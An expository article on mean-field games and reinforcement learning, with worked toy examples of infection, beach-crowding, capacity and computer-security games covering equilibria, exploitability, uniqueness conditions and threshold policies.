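# Mean-field games and reinforcement learning: rewards that depend on the population, and how equilibria are computed for markets and epidemics

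## What is a mean-field game, and what does an agent in it respond to?

A mean-field game is a mathematical model of a very large number of decision-makers who affect one another only through the population as a whole. Each participant, whether a person, a firm or a machine, has its own state and chooses its own actions. Its reward depends on these and on how everyone else's states are distributed, such as the share of a town that is infected or the quality of rival products on the market. No participant is large enough to change that distribution alone, so the theory replaces the population with one typical participant who faces a distribution. A solution combines a way of behaving that is best given the distribution with a distribution that results when everyone behaves that way. Researchers have used such games to study epidemics, road traffic, pedestrian crowds, energy production and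 financial markets. More recently they have used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, to find the solutions.

### Learning among many learners

Reinforcement learning works best when one agent learns in an environment whose dynamics don't change. Adding agents causes two problems, one of which is that the number of joint actions grows exponentially. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates that if each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions, ten have 9,765,625, and twenty have about 9.5 × 10¹³. Joint states multiply in the same way, so a method that tabulates every combination becomes infeasible well before the population reaches the size of a village.

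The other problem is that all the agents learn at once. Subramanian and Mahajan (2019) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Stationary Mean-field Games* that each agent sees the others as part of its environment, which keeps changing as they update their policies. An algorithm built for a fixed environment is then learning a target that keeps changing.

Mean-field games avoid both problems by making two assumptions, which Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2024) state in *Learning in Mean Field Games*. All agents share the same rewards and the same rules for moving between states, and the others affect each agent only through the share of agents in each state, not through who they are. This list of shares is the population distribution, or mean field, written $\mu$. It has one entry per state, however many agents there are. If we hold $\mu$ fixed, the agents no longer interact, so each one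 faces a single-agent problem.

### The problem one agent solves

That single-agent problem is a Markov decision process. At each date the agent is in a state $x$, takes an action $a$, collects a reward $r(x,a)$, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on $x$ and $a$. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent wants the largest expected sum of discounted rewards, where a reward $n$ dates ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^n$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The value of a state is the discounted sum an agent can expect from there on. By Bellman's equation, it equals today's reward plus $\gamma$ times the expected value of tomorrow's state.

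A mean-field game adds one more argument. The reward becomes $r(x,a,\mu)$, a population-coupled reward, and the transition probabilities may depend on $\mu$ too. The agent whose problem stands for everyone's is the representative agent. If the distribution stays at $\mu$, its total reward under policy $\pi$ is

$$J(\pi;\mu)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n\ge 0}\gamma^n\, r(x_n,a_n,\mu)\Big],\qquad x_0\sim\mu .$$

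A toy game with two states makes this concrete. (All its numbers are calculations from the rules below, not published findings.) An agent is either healthy, $x=0$, or infected, $x=1$, so the mean $z$ of the distribution is simply the share infected. An infected agent loses $k+z$ per date. Here $k=0.1$ is a baseline risk, and the $z$ is there because care gets worse as the clinics fill up. Any agent can pay a protection cost $\lambda=0.4$ to be healthy at the next date for certain; call this $a=1$. Without protection an infected agent stays infected, and a healthy one falls ill with probability ½. The discount factor is also ½. In symbols,

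$$r(x,a,\mu)=-(k+z)\,x-\lambda a .$$

Healthy agents in this game never gain from protecting themselves, because protection lowers their reward by 0.4 and its expected benefit is only 0.3 even when everyone else is infected. So the only choice left to determine is the probability $q$ that an infected agent protects itself.

### Two maps and a fixed point

Take a distribution and ask which policy does best against it. The answer is the best response,

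$$\mathrm{BR}(\mu)=\arg\max_\pi J(\pi;\mu).$$

In the toy game, an infected agent who never protects itself loses $k+z$ at every date, which is worth $-2(k+z)$ in total at a discount factor of ½. Bellman's equation for a healthy agent who never protects itself is $V(0)=\tfrac12\big(\tfrac12V(0)+\tfrac12V(1)\big)$, which gives $V(0)=V(1)/3$. Being healthy rather than infected is therefore worth $\tfrac43(k+z)$. Protection delivers that benefit one date later, so its value today is $\tfrac23(k+z)$, which equals the cost of 0.4 when $z=\tfrac12$. An infected agent should therefore protect itself if more than half the population is infected, but not if less than half is. At exactly half it is indifferent, and every $q$ is a best response.

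Now go the other way. Take a policy, let everyone follow it, and find the distribution that results:

$$M(\pi)=\{\mu:\ \mu=P_{\mu,\pi}^{\top}\mu\},$$

where $P_{\mu,\pi}$ is the matrix of probabilities of moving from one state to another when everyone uses $\pi$. This is the induced distribution, the one that reproduces itself from date to date. In the toy game it comes from balancing flows. A share $(1-z)/2$ of the population falls ill at each date and a share $qz$ recovers, and the two are equal when $z=1/(1+2q)$.

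A mean-field equilibrium is a policy $\pi^*$ and a distribution $\mu^*$ such that $\pi^*$ is a best response to $\mu^*$ and $\mu^*$ is the distribution that $\pi^*$ induces. *Bench-MFG* (Magnino, Shen and colleagues, 2026) combines these two conditions into a single fixed-point map, $\Gamma(\mu)=M(\mathrm{BR}(\mu))$, whose fixed points are the equilibrium distributions. In the toy game, if every infected agent protects itself, only a third of the population is infected and protection isn't worthwhile. If nobody does, everyone ends up infected and protection becomes worthwhile, so neither case is an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, $q=\tfrac12$ and half the population is infected, which leaves agents indifferent and with no reason to change.

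An agent in a mean-field game responds to its own state and to a forecast of the population, not to any individual. In the usual formulation, it uses the forecast to choose its policy and does not observe the population while following that policy. For example, the equilibrium policy in the toy game is "if infected, protect yourself half the time", and $z$ does not appear in it. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006), in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games*, justify this by treating the population's path as an outside signal while the agent optimises. They argue that in a large population, one agent's choice should have a vanishing effect on that path.

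Laurière and colleagues acknowledge that agents who follow such a policy behave optimally only against the equilibrium distribution and cannot adjust if the population strays from it. Shocks that hit everyone at once make this problem worse, because then nobody can forecast the distribution with certainty, even knowing what everyone else will do. Policies that take $\mu$ as an input solve this problem but are much harder to compute.

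### How far from equilibrium, and how far from the best

Given some policy, how close is it to an equilibrium? Exploitability measures this by what a single defector could gain:

$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi';\mu^\pi)-J(\pi;\mu^\pi),\qquad \mu^\pi=M(\pi).$$

Exploitability is the most that one agent can gain by changing its policy while the rest of the population keeps to $\pi$ and the distribution stays the one $\pi$ produces. It is zero at an equilibrium and positive everywhere else. It is practical to calculate because it takes one single-agent problem and no prior knowledge of the equilibrium. Laurière and colleagues warn against relying instead on whether successive guesses at the distribution have stopped moving, because some algorithms take smaller and smaller steps by construction and will appear to settle whether or not they have reached an equilibrium.

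A different question is which common policy would be best for the population. The planner's optimum, which the literature also calls mean-field control, is the policy that maximises $J(\pi;M(\pi))$. The distribution now moves with the policy instead of standing still. The toy game gives the following figures, with rewards summed over a discounted lifetime and averaged over the population:

| What infected agents do | Share infected | Reward per agent | Best a lone deviator can get | Exploitability |
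|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never protect | 1 | −2.20 | −1.80 | 0.40 |
| Protect half the time | 1/2 | −0.80 | −0.80 | 0 |
| Always protect | 1/3 | −0.56 | −0.48 | 0.07 |

The planner picks the bottom row, where everyone is better off than at the equilibrium. Selfish agents would not stay there, because each could gain 0.07 by leaving protection to the others.

The gap comes from what each party counts. Subramanian and Mahajan write it as a chain rule. When everyone shifts policy a little, reward changes directly, because agents act differently, and indirectly, because the distribution moves:

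$$\frac{dJ}{dq}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial q}+\frac{\partial J}{\partial z}\,\frac{dz}{dq}.$$

A lone agent takes $z$ as given and considers only $\partial J/\partial q$, while a planner considers the whole expression. Suppose the toy population is at its equilibrium, with its starting state held at half infected. The direct effect is zero because agents are indifferent. The indirect effect depends on how $z$ affects rewards and how $q$ affects $z$. Since half the population is infected at every date, a small rise in $z$ lowers the average agent's reward by ½ of that rise per date, or by 1 times the rise over a discounted lifetime. A rise in $q$ lowers $z$, with $dz/dq=-2/(1+2q)^2=-\tfrac12$. The product is $+\tfrac12$, so a little more protection by everyone would help everyone, but no individual has an incentive to increase their own protection.

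The price of anarchy is the ratio of the equilibrium's cost to the planner's. If there are several equilibria, the worst one is used by convention. In the toy game the ratio is 0.80/0.556, or 1.44. Garrido-Merchán calculates it for a classic traffic example with two roads. Each driver's cost on the first road is the fraction of all drivers who use it, and the cost on the second is always 1. Selfish drivers all take the first road and each have a cost of 1, while a planner would split them evenly for an average cost of 0.75, so the price of anarchy is 4/3.

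### Steady states and moving crowds

The discussion so far has assumed a stationary equilibrium, in which the policy and the distribution do not change over time. Individuals still change state, for example by falling ill or recovering, but the share of the population in each state stays constant. This assumption suits an industry in its long-run pattern, but not an epidemic wave or a crowd leaving a stadium, where the main interest is how the distribution changes over time.

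A time-varying equilibrium starts from a given distribution and consists of a policy and a distribution for every date, with each sequence consistent with the other. If the toy game has only two dates and everyone starts infected, nobody protects themselves at the last date, because the benefit would arrive after the game ends. At the earlier date, protection lowers an agent's reward by 0.4 and avoids a later loss of $\tfrac12(0.1+z_1)$, where $z_1$ is the share infected at the second date. The two are equal when $z_1=0.7$, so 30% of the population protects itself at the start and the share infected falls from 1 to 0.7. The policy has to depend on the date even though the rules never change. Laurière and colleagues point out that this is also true in general for games with no end date, because the same state and action bring different rewards on different dates while the distribution is changing.

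A stationary equilibrium consists of one policy and one distribution, while a time-varying equilibrium over $T$ steps consists of $T$ policies and $T+1$ distributions. In the stationary case, a program can find the best response by applying Bellman's equation repeatedly, which shrinks the error by a factor of $\gamma$ each time. Finding the induced distribution is harder when the crowd affects transitions, because $\mu$ also appears inside the matrix $P_{\mu,\pi}$. In practice, people apply the transitions repeatedly until the result settles. In the time-varying case, each half of the calculation finishes in a known number of steps. A program computes the policies backward from the last date, then the distributions forward from the first. With many states or a long horizon, storing them all becomes difficult. One compromise summarises the whole path by a discounted average, $(1-\gamma)\sum_n\gamma^n\mu_n$,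 which still depends on the starting distribution but lets agents keep a single policy.

### Where the idea came from, and a namesake

Economists studied games of this kind first. *Anonymous Sequential Games* (Jovanovic and Rosenthal, 1986 working paper, published in a journal in 1988) models players who meet repeatedly and care about the distribution of the others rather than their identities. According to Bergin and Bernhardt (1989), in *Anonymous Sequential Games with Aggregate Uncertainty*, Jovanovic and Rosenthal proved that an equilibrium exists when the distribution evolves without randomness. Bergin and Bernhardt then extended the proof to populations that face common shocks. Industrial economists later developed a similar concept. *Oblivious Equilibrium*, by Weintraub, Benkard and Van Roy, proposed it for firms that respond to their own state and the industry's long-run average and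 ignore what their rivals are currently doing.

The modern theory dates from 2006 and comes from control engineering and mathematics, with an idea borrowed from the physics of large particle systems. Huang and colleagues worked in continuous time with agents whose states drift and fluctuate randomly, and called the two steps the "best response map" and the "measure-flow inducing map". In the same year Lasry and Lions started from games of $N$ players, rigorously derived the mean-field equations as $N$ goes to infinity, and proved general results on when the solution is unique; a longer account followed in 2007. The equations come as a pair, one running backward in time for the value of each state and the other running forward for the distribution. This is the continuous version of the two-date calculation above. A mean-field equilibrium is also an approximate equilibrium of the game with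 finitely many players, and the approximation improves as their number grows.

"Mean-field reinforcement learning" often refers to a method for a finite set of agents, rather than to learning in a mean-field game. An agent's estimate of how good an action is would normally depend on the actions of all the other agents. In *Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Yang and colleagues split this estimate into pairwise terms, one for each neighbour, and then replace the neighbours with a single imaginary one that takes their average action $\bar a$. Each agent then has to learn only $Q(s,a,\bar a)$, where $s$ is the state of the environment and $a$ is the agent's own action. *Causal Mean Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on this method. Its policy is a softmax over these values, which gives better actions higher probability, and it uses the neighbours' average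 action from the previous step.

Garrido-Merchán classes Yang's approach as a modelling choice rather than a limit theorem, because it does not take the population to infinity or require the average to be the one that optimal behaviour would produce. In the toy game, an infected agent in Yang's approach would respond to how many of its neighbours had just chosen protection, while an agent in a mean-field game would respond to the share of the whole population that will be infected if everyone reasons as it does.

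## How can the population enter an agent's reward, and when does that change its behaviour?

An agent's forecast of the population distribution $\mu$ affects its behaviour only if it changes which policy is best. Whether it does depends on where $\mu$ appears in the rules of the game.

### Reward or dynamics, and how much of the distribution

The population can affect an agent's reward, through $r(x,a,\mu)$, or its next state, through the transition probabilities. In the toy infection game, the share infected changes only the penalty for being infected. In an epidemic model from the benchmark by Magnino and colleagues, it changes the transition probabilities instead. A healthy agent chooses a level of social contact $u$ between 0 and 1 and falls ill with probability $\beta u$ times the share infected. Its reward is $u$, minus a fixed penalty $C$ if it is infected. This reward does not depend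 on the population, but contact still becomes less attractive as the infection spreads. In the crowd-motion example of Laurière and colleagues, the population can enter either way, since a dense area either makes walkers spend more effort or slows them down.

Games also differ in how much of $\mu$ an agent needs to forecast. People choosing a spot on a beach need to know how crowded every spot is. In the toy game the mean $z$ is enough. Light (2025), in *Computing and Learning Stationary Mean Field Equilibria with Scalar Interactions*, studies games of this simpler type, in which agents interact through one number or a few, and gives examples from inventory competition and online marketplaces. Light and Weintraub (2020), in *Mean Field Equilibrium*, describe firms that sell the same product and invest in capacity. A firm in state $x$ can produce $\bar q(x)$, and its reward is

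$$r(x,a,\mu)=P(Q)\,\bar q(x)-\lambda a,\qquad Q=\sum_y \bar q(y)\,\mu(y),$$

where $P$ is the market price, which falls as average output $Q$ rises, and $\lambda$ is the unit cost of investment. The firm needs a forecast of $Q$ and nothing else about its rivals.

An agent's reward can depend on other agents' actions as well as their states. For example, a trader selling a large holding cares how fast everyone else is selling. Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games, with Applications to Economics*, note that this coupling through actions is especially common in economics and finance. It adds little difficulty in principle, because the share of agents who are in state $x$ and take action $a$ is $\mu(x)\pi(a|x)$, as Subramanian and Mahajan point out.

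### Terms that no agent can move

One of the test games of Subramanian and Mahajan has 100 firms that decide whether to invest in the quality of their products. For a single product the reward is

$$r(x,a,\mu)=d\,x-c\,z-\lambda a,$$

where $x$ is the firm's own quality and $z$ is the average quality in the market. Better rivals hurt the firm, so one might expect $c$ to affect how much it invests. It has no effect. Suppose that a reward consists of a private part $\psi(x,a)$ plus any function $h(\mu)$ of the population alone. With $\mu$ held fixed,

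$$J(\pi;\mu)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{n\ge0}\gamma^n\psi(x_n,a_n)\Big]+\frac{h(\mu)}{1-\gamma}.$$

The last term is the same for every policy, so it does not affect the best response and cancels out of exploitability. The game therefore has the same equilibria for every value of $c$, including negative values.

With the published values $c=0.21$ and $\gamma=0.9$, a rise in average quality from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers every firm's discounted lifetime reward by 0.42 (a calculation from the formula), and a planner concerned with welfare would take this into account. Firms in this game respond to average quality only through the dynamics, because an investment brings half as much improvement once $z$ reaches 0.4.

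The result is exact only for an infinite population. With 100 firms, each firm's own quality has a weight of 1/100 in the average. The term $-cz$ then lowers the 0.31 earned per unit of quality by 0.0021, which is too little to matter in practice.

A population term changes incentives when it multiplies something the agent controls. In the toy game the reward is $-kx-zx-\lambda a$, and the factor $x$ in the middle term means that an agent can escape the loss $z$ by recovering, so the value of protection, $\tfrac23(k+z)$, rises with $z$. Now suppose that healthy people lose $z$ too, perhaps because the epidemic closes their workplaces. The reward becomes $-kx-z-\lambda a$. Infection now harms more people, but protection is worth only $\tfrac23k$, or 0.07, which is less than the 0.4 an agent gives up to protect itself. Nobody protects themselves, everyone ends up infected, and each agent's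 lifetime reward is −2.20. If all infected agents protected themselves, a third of the population would be infected and the average lifetime reward would be −1.00.

Some rewards contain both kinds of term. Perrin, Perolat and colleagues (2020), in *Fictitious Play for Mean Field Games*, test their method on a game in which agents want to stay close to the average position. The relevant part of the reward expands to

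$$-\tfrac{\kappa}{2}(z-x)^2=-\tfrac{\kappa}{2}z^2+\kappa zx-\tfrac{\kappa}{2}x^2 .$$

The first term has no effect on behaviour and the last is private. Only $\kappa zx$ draws an agent towards the others.

### Helping others and encouraging them

Two questions about other people's actions are easy to confuse. The first is whether their action helps or hurts me, which is a question about externalities. The second is whether their action makes mine more worthwhile, which is a question about strategic complements and substitutes. Formally, Lee, Rengarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games with Strategic Complementarities*, build their definition of complements on increasing differences. If $f(a,b)$ is my payoff when I do $a$ and others do $b$, then for $a'\ge a$ and $b'\ge b$

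$$f(a',b')-f(a,b')\ \ge\ f(a',b)-f(a,b),$$

so that doing more gains me at least as much when others do more. With substitutes the inequality runs the other way. An externality concerns only how $f$ changes with $b$ while $a$ stays fixed.

In the toy game, an infected agent that otherwise never protects itself gains 0.73 from doing so once if nobody else does, and only 0.29 if all other infected agents do. Other people's protection makes me better off and also weakens my reason to protect myself, so this positive externality comes with substitutes. All four combinations occur:

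| | Substitutes | Complements |
|---|---|---|
| Others' action helps me | Protection in the toy game | Effort in an online labour market, where good work by others attracts customers |
| Others' action hurts me | Rival firms adding capacity | Buying weapons in an arms race |

Researchers do not always separate the population's effect on an agent's reward from its effect on the agent's incentive to act. Subramanian and Mahajan present their infection model as representative of problems with positive externalities, among which they list both flu vaccination and network effects. But people have less reason to get vaccinated when their neighbours are vaccinated, whereas each new user of a messaging service gives others more reason to join.

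Agents' efforts to protect themselves from infection can be either complements or substitutes. Lee and colleagues class their own infection model as one with complements. In it, effort adds to an agent's health and infection subtracts from it, but health cannot fall below zero. An agent whose health is at zero gains nothing from its effort, so effort is more worthwhile when infection is rare. In the toy game, infection doesn't wipe out anything the agent has built up, and a more widespread epidemic only increases the penalty for being ill. Lee and colleagues' model also has a term for the population's average immunity, which is a positive externality and, by the argument above, does not motivate any agent.

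### Rewards that discourage crowding

Perrin and colleagues also introduced the beach bar process, in which people want to be near a bar but away from crowds. On a circular beach with 100 positions, a population that starts evenly spread gathers in a peak around the bar. In a variant where the bar has an even chance of closing halfway through, people start moving away before they know whether it will close.

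The version of Magnino and colleagues has seven spots, numbered 0 to 6, with the bar at 3, and the reward

$$r(x,a,\mu)=-c_1|a|-c_2(x-3)^2-\alpha\,\mu(x).$$

The problem can be solved by hand if we ignore walking and let each person pick a spot once, with $c_2=3$ and $\alpha=40$, one of the benchmark's settings. At an equilibrium all occupied spots must be equally good, since otherwise someone would move. This puts 35% of people at the bar, 27.5% at each adjacent spot, and 5% at each of the next spots out. Everyone receives a penalty of 14, and the two ends of the beach stay empty because the distance penalty alone is 27 there.

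The Lasry–Lions condition makes the idea of discouraging crowds precise. It applies to rewards of the form $r(x,a,\mu)=\psi(x,a)+g(x,\mu)$, where $\psi$ is private and $g$ depends on the agent's own state and the population. For any two distributions $\mu$ and $\mu'$ it requires

$$\sum_x\big(g(x,\mu)-g(x,\mu')\big)\big(\mu(x)-\mu'(x)\big)\le 0 .$$

In other words, states that become more crowded must on balance become less rewarding. The strict version requires the sum to be negative whenever the distributions differ. In the beach example the sum is $-\alpha\sum_x(\mu(x)-\mu'(x))^2$, so the strict version holds. Authors who minimise costs instead of maximising rewards reverse the sign.

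The condition is also easy to check when agents interact through one number. Suppose that $g(x,\mu)=\varphi(M)\,m(x)$, where $M$ is the population average of $m$. The sum is then $(\varphi(M)-\varphi(M'))(M-M')$, which is never positive if $\varphi$ falls as $M$ rises. The toy game satisfies the condition because its sum is $-(z-z')^2$, and the capacity game does because the price falls with output. The game of staying close to the average does not, since its sum is $+\kappa(z-z')^2$.

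### Why crowd aversion rules out a second equilibrium

The proof takes a few lines when the population does not affect transitions and everyone starts from a given distribution. Let $(\pi,\mu)$ and $(\pi',\mu')$ be two time-varying equilibria with the same start. Write $\Psi(\pi)$ for the discounted sum of private rewards under $\pi$, and

$$G(\mu,\mu')=\sum_n\gamma^n\sum_x g(x,\mu_n)\,\mu'_n(x)$$

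for the population part of the reward that an agent following $\pi'$ collects while the crowd follows $\pi$. This formula uses the assumption about transitions: an agent following $\pi'$ is in state $x$ at date $n$ with probability $\mu'_n(x)$, whatever the crowd does. Each policy is a best response to its own distribution, so

$$\Psi(\pi)+G(\mu,\mu)\ge\Psi(\pi')+G(\mu,\mu'),$$
$$\Psi(\pi')+G(\mu',\mu')\ge\Psi(\pi)+G(\mu',\mu).$$

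Adding the two lines cancels the private rewards and leaves

$$\sum_n\gamma^n\sum_x\big(g(x,\mu_n)-g(x,\mu'_n)\big)\big(\mu_n(x)-\mu'_n(x)\big)\ge0 .$$

The strict condition makes each date's sum negative unless $\mu_n=\mu'_n$, so the two distributions must coincide at every date. Under the weak condition, both lines must hold with equality, so $\pi'$ is also a best response to $\mu$. If best responses are unique, the two equilibria coincide. *Finite mean field games* (2018) also proves uniqueness under the weak condition, whereas an earlier theorem required the strict one.

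The argument does not carry over directly to stationary equilibria with discounting. A deviating agent starts from the crowd's distribution, so the states it visits, weighted by discounting, differ from the distribution its policy would eventually induce. Uniqueness can then fail. In a small example, people choose between two spots, with a loss of $\mu(x)$ per date for crowding, a penalty of ½ for switching, a discount factor of ½ and no random movement. The strict condition holds. Yet if 70% of people are at one spot, moving to the other saves 0.4 over a lifetime, which is less than the switching penalty, so everybody stays. Every split between 25/75 and 75/25 is a stationary equilibrium. Magnino and colleagues use a similar game but occasionally send agents to random spots, which leaves a single stationary distribution.

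Light and Weintraub prove uniqueness for stationary equilibria under different conditions. The main one is that an agent's chance of reaching a higher state rises with its own current state and falls when others' states are higher. In the capacity game, this means firms invest less when their rivals are stronger. By the calculation above, the reward in their capacity example satisfies the weak form of the Lasry–Lions condition, although they write that the condition does not hold in their applications. For that example, their theorem covers the stationary case, which the short proof does not.

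The Lasry–Lions condition is sufficient but not necessary for a unique equilibrium. *On monotonicity conditions for Mean Field Games* (2022) proposes two alternative conditions that also guarantee uniqueness.

### A beach with two bars

Magnino and colleagues reverse the crowding term in a second beach game. It has bars at spots 2 and 4, and people enjoy company:

$$r(x,a,\mu)=-c_1|a|-c_2\min\{|x-2|,|x-4|\}+\alpha\,\mu(x).$$

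The Lasry–Lions sum is now $+\alpha\sum_x(\mu(x)-\mu'(x))^2$, so the condition fails. With the benchmark's values $\alpha=60$ and $c_2=15$, each person earns 60 per date if everyone is at the left bar, and anyone who leaves earns at most 0. The same holds at the right bar, so there are at least two equilibria.

Magnino and colleagues state that there are exactly two equilibria when $\alpha$ is much larger than $c_2$ and $c_2$ is much larger than $c_1$. Without random movement there are more. If everyone is at the far end of the beach, two steps from the nearest bar, each person earns $60-30=30$ per date. Someone who walks to the bar alone earns 0, so nobody goes. By the same reasoning, everyone gathering at any one of the seven spots is an equilibrium, and in some of these equilibria people earn half of what they would if everyone were at a bar.

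### Potential games and cyclic games

In a potential game, all the rewards come from a single function of the distribution, the potential. The reward in state $x$ is the slope of that function as more people enter $x$. When $g$ is smooth, such a function exists if the influence between states is symmetric: extra people in state $y$ must change the reward in state $x$ exactly as extra people in $x$ change the reward in $y$. (Only differences between states count, because adding the same amount to every state's reward changes nothing.)

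Both beach games meet this test, because crowding at one spot has no effect on the reward at another. In the simplified one-bar game, the potential is

$$-3\sum_x(x-3)^2\mu(x)-20\sum_x\mu(x)^2,$$

and the equilibrium maximises it. Finding the equilibrium is then an ordinary optimisation problem, as if a planner were choosing the distribution. This planner has the wrong objective, however. The average reward has 40 in place of 20, because a person who joins a crowded spot also makes it worse for those already there. Maximising the average reward puts only 27.5% of people at the bar, 23.75% on each side and 12.5% on each of the next spots, and cuts the average loss from 14 to 13.2.

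A game with a potential can have more than one equilibrium. The one-bar potential is concave with one peak, but the term $+30\sum_x\mu(x)^2$ in the two-bar game creates a peak at each bar. A potential does restrict how a population can behave over time. Höfer (2026), in *Convergence of Potential Mean-Field Games via Lyapunov Methods*, studies potential games in which agents drift and fluctuate randomly on a circle, or its higher-dimensional equivalent, and discount the future. In these games, no equilibrium can cycle forever, even if the reward favours crowding. If there is only one stationary equilibrium, every time-varying equilibrium converges to it. There is only one when the potential penalises crowding, because the function whose critical points are the stationary equilibria is then strictly convex.

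Rock-paper-scissors has no potential because its states influence each other's rewards in opposite directions. In the version by Magnino and colleagues, each agent's state is rock, paper or scissors, and its reward is the share of the population it beats minus the share that beats it. More paper players lower the reward for rock, while more rock players raise the reward for paper. Magnino and colleagues call games built on such opposite influences cyclic games.

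If agents can change state freely, no state can have a positive reward at equilibrium, because the population's average reward is always zero. Scissors therefore cannot be more common than paper, or rock would have a positive reward. Likewise, paper cannot be more common than rock, and rock cannot be more common than scissors, so each share must be one third. The Lasry–Lions sum is zero for every pair of distributions, so the game satisfies the weak condition but not the strict one. The equilibrium is unique but can be hard to reach. If everyone starts with rock and keeps switching to the best response, the population moves to paper, then scissors, then rock again.

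### When the population changes the dynamics

The Lasry–Lions condition assumes that the population does not affect transitions. If it does, the formula for $G$ used in the proof no longer holds. An agent that follows $\pi'$ while the crowd follows $\pi$ moves through the states differently from an agent in a crowd that follows $\pi'$, so its distribution is no longer $\mu'$, and the two inequalities no longer combine.

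The epidemic model from the start of this section can have more than one stationary equilibrium, even though its reward has no population term that could favour or discourage crowding. It has at least two with the benchmark's values, $\beta=0.5$, a recovery probability of 0.1 and $C=5$, and a discount factor of 0.9 chosen for this calculation. In one, nobody is infected, so contact is safe and everyone chooses full contact. In the other, 10.6% of people are infected, healthy agents average 22% of full contact, and the risk of illness exactly offsets the benefit of contact.

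Cecchin, Di Persio and Fraccarolo (2026), in *A uniqueness result for finite-state mean field games with non-separable Hamiltonian*, restore uniqueness by strengthening the assumptions. In their continuous-time model with $S$ states, an agent's rate of moving is the rate it chooses plus a term that depends on the population. The equilibrium is unique over any finite horizon if

$$C_f>S(S-1)\big[9L_b^2+2DL_b\big].$$

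Here $C_f$ measures how strongly costs penalise crowding, $L_b$ how sensitive the movement rates are to the population, and $D$ the largest difference in value between two states. The penalty on crowding must outweigh the crowd's influence on movement, and the requirement disappears when $L_b=0$. Their general bound on $D$ grows with the length of the game, so long games may need a very large penalty.

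The theorem also limits how the population can influence an agent. With two states, the marginal effect of the infected share on the infection rate must fall to zero as that share approaches zero. Ordinary contagion does not meet this requirement because the infection rate is proportional to the infected share, so the first few cases each raise the risk as much as later ones do.

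## What do agents do when protecting themselves also protects others?

Agents protect themselves less than would be best for the group, and the healthier the group is, the less they do. This happens even in the two-state infection game. A richer model, in which infection is a matter of degree, shows why and can be solved almost entirely by hand.

### A laboratory full of computers

*Mean Field Stochastic Games with Binary Action Spaces and Monotone Costs* (Huang and Ma, 2017) describes a laboratory where each computer has a main user but colleagues sometimes borrow it. Daily use and exposure to malware gradually degrade each computer. Its user can ignore this or spend some effort updating the security software and cleaning up the disk, which returns the machine to perfect condition. Neglected machines make matters worse for everyone, because people share machines and malware can spread.

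In the version that later researchers use, the state $x$ is an infection level between 0 (healthy) and 1. An agent that does nothing, $a=0$, moves to a uniformly random point between $x$ and 1. An agent that repairs its machine, $a=1$, is at 0 on the next date. The reward has the same form as in the toy game,

$$r(x,a,\mu)=-(k+z)\,x-\lambda a,$$

where $z$ is now the average infection level, $k$ the baseline risk and $\lambda$ the cost of a repair. Neglect is quick to do harm. On average a machine covers half of its remaining distance to 1 at each date, so a clean machine averages 0.5 after one date without repair, 0.75 after two and 0.875 after three.

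Subramanian and Mahajan credit the model to Huang and Ma and to *How Bad Are Selfish Investments in Network Security?* (2011), in which Jiang, Anantharam and Walrand examined how much security a network loses when its users invest only for their own benefit. Huang and Ma also intend the model to describe flu vaccination, where $x$ is a person's risk level and the vaccine is the repair.

The model has since become a standard test case. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) both use a version with ten infection levels. Both papers infer the rewards that would explain agents' behaviour.

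### Why the best response is a threshold

Suppose an agent expects the average infection to stay at $z$. Let $W(x)$ be its expected discounted cost from state $x$ onward if it behaves as well as possible, which is the value of the state with the sign reversed. Bellman's equation is

$$W(x)=(k+z)\,x+\min\big\{\gamma\,\overline W(x),\ \ \lambda+\gamma W(0)\big\},\qquad \overline W(x)=\frac{1}{1-x}\int_x^1 W(y)\,dy .$$

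The agent suffers today's loss $(k+z)x$ whatever it does. It then chooses between waiting, which leads to a random worse state, and paying $\lambda$ to start again from 0. Repair is worthwhile when

$$\gamma\big[\overline W(x)-W(0)\big]\ \ge\ \lambda .$$

The right side is constant. If the left side rises with $x$, an agent that repairs at some infection level also repairs at every higher one, so its policy is a threshold policy. The proof therefore only has to show that $\overline W$ rises with $x$, which Huang and Ma do by induction.

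1. Start from the guess that $W$ is zero everywhere and apply the right side of Bellman's equation again and again. The guesses converge to the true $W$.
2. Suppose the current guess never falls as $x$ rises. If $\omega$ is the random draw, uniform between 0 and 1, a neglected machine moves from $x$ to $x+(1-x)\omega$, which equals $\omega+(1-\omega)x$. For the same draw, a machine that starts worse ends up worse. The expected cost of waiting therefore never falls as $x$ rises either.
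3. The smaller of the two options then never falls as $x$ rises, because repair costs the same from every state. Adding $(k+z)x$, which does rise, produces a new guess that rises with $x$.
4. This property survives every round and carries over to the limit, so $W$ and $\overline W$ both rise.

The argument assumes only that an agent's loss grows with its own infection, that repair brings every machine to the same state, and that without repair, machines that start out more infected tend to stay more infected.

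If the repair cost is low enough that $\lambda\le\gamma(k+z)/2$, the agent repairs at every date, even when its machine is clean. If $\lambda>2\gamma(k+z)/(2-\gamma)$, it never repairs. For values of $\lambda$ between these bounds, it has a threshold $\theta$ strictly between 0 and 1. With the values that Subramanian and Mahajan use, $k=0.2$, $\lambda=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the two inequalities imply that an agent would repair at every date only if average infection were above 0.91, and never if it were below about 0.11.

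If the game has a last date, the best response is still a threshold policy, but with a separate threshold for each date.

### Why a healthier population waits longer

At the threshold, an agent is indifferent between repairing now and waiting. If it waits, its infection can only get worse, so it will be above the threshold at the next date and will repair then. The choice is therefore between repairing today and repairing tomorrow, and the two are equal when

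$$\gamma\,(k+z)\,\frac{1+\theta}{2}\;=\;(1-\gamma)\,\big(\lambda+\gamma W(0)\big).$$

The left side is the loss from delaying the repair, because tomorrow the machine will have an average infection of $(1+\theta)/2$ instead of 0. The right side is the gain, because the agent postpones the repair cost, and everything that follows it, by one date.

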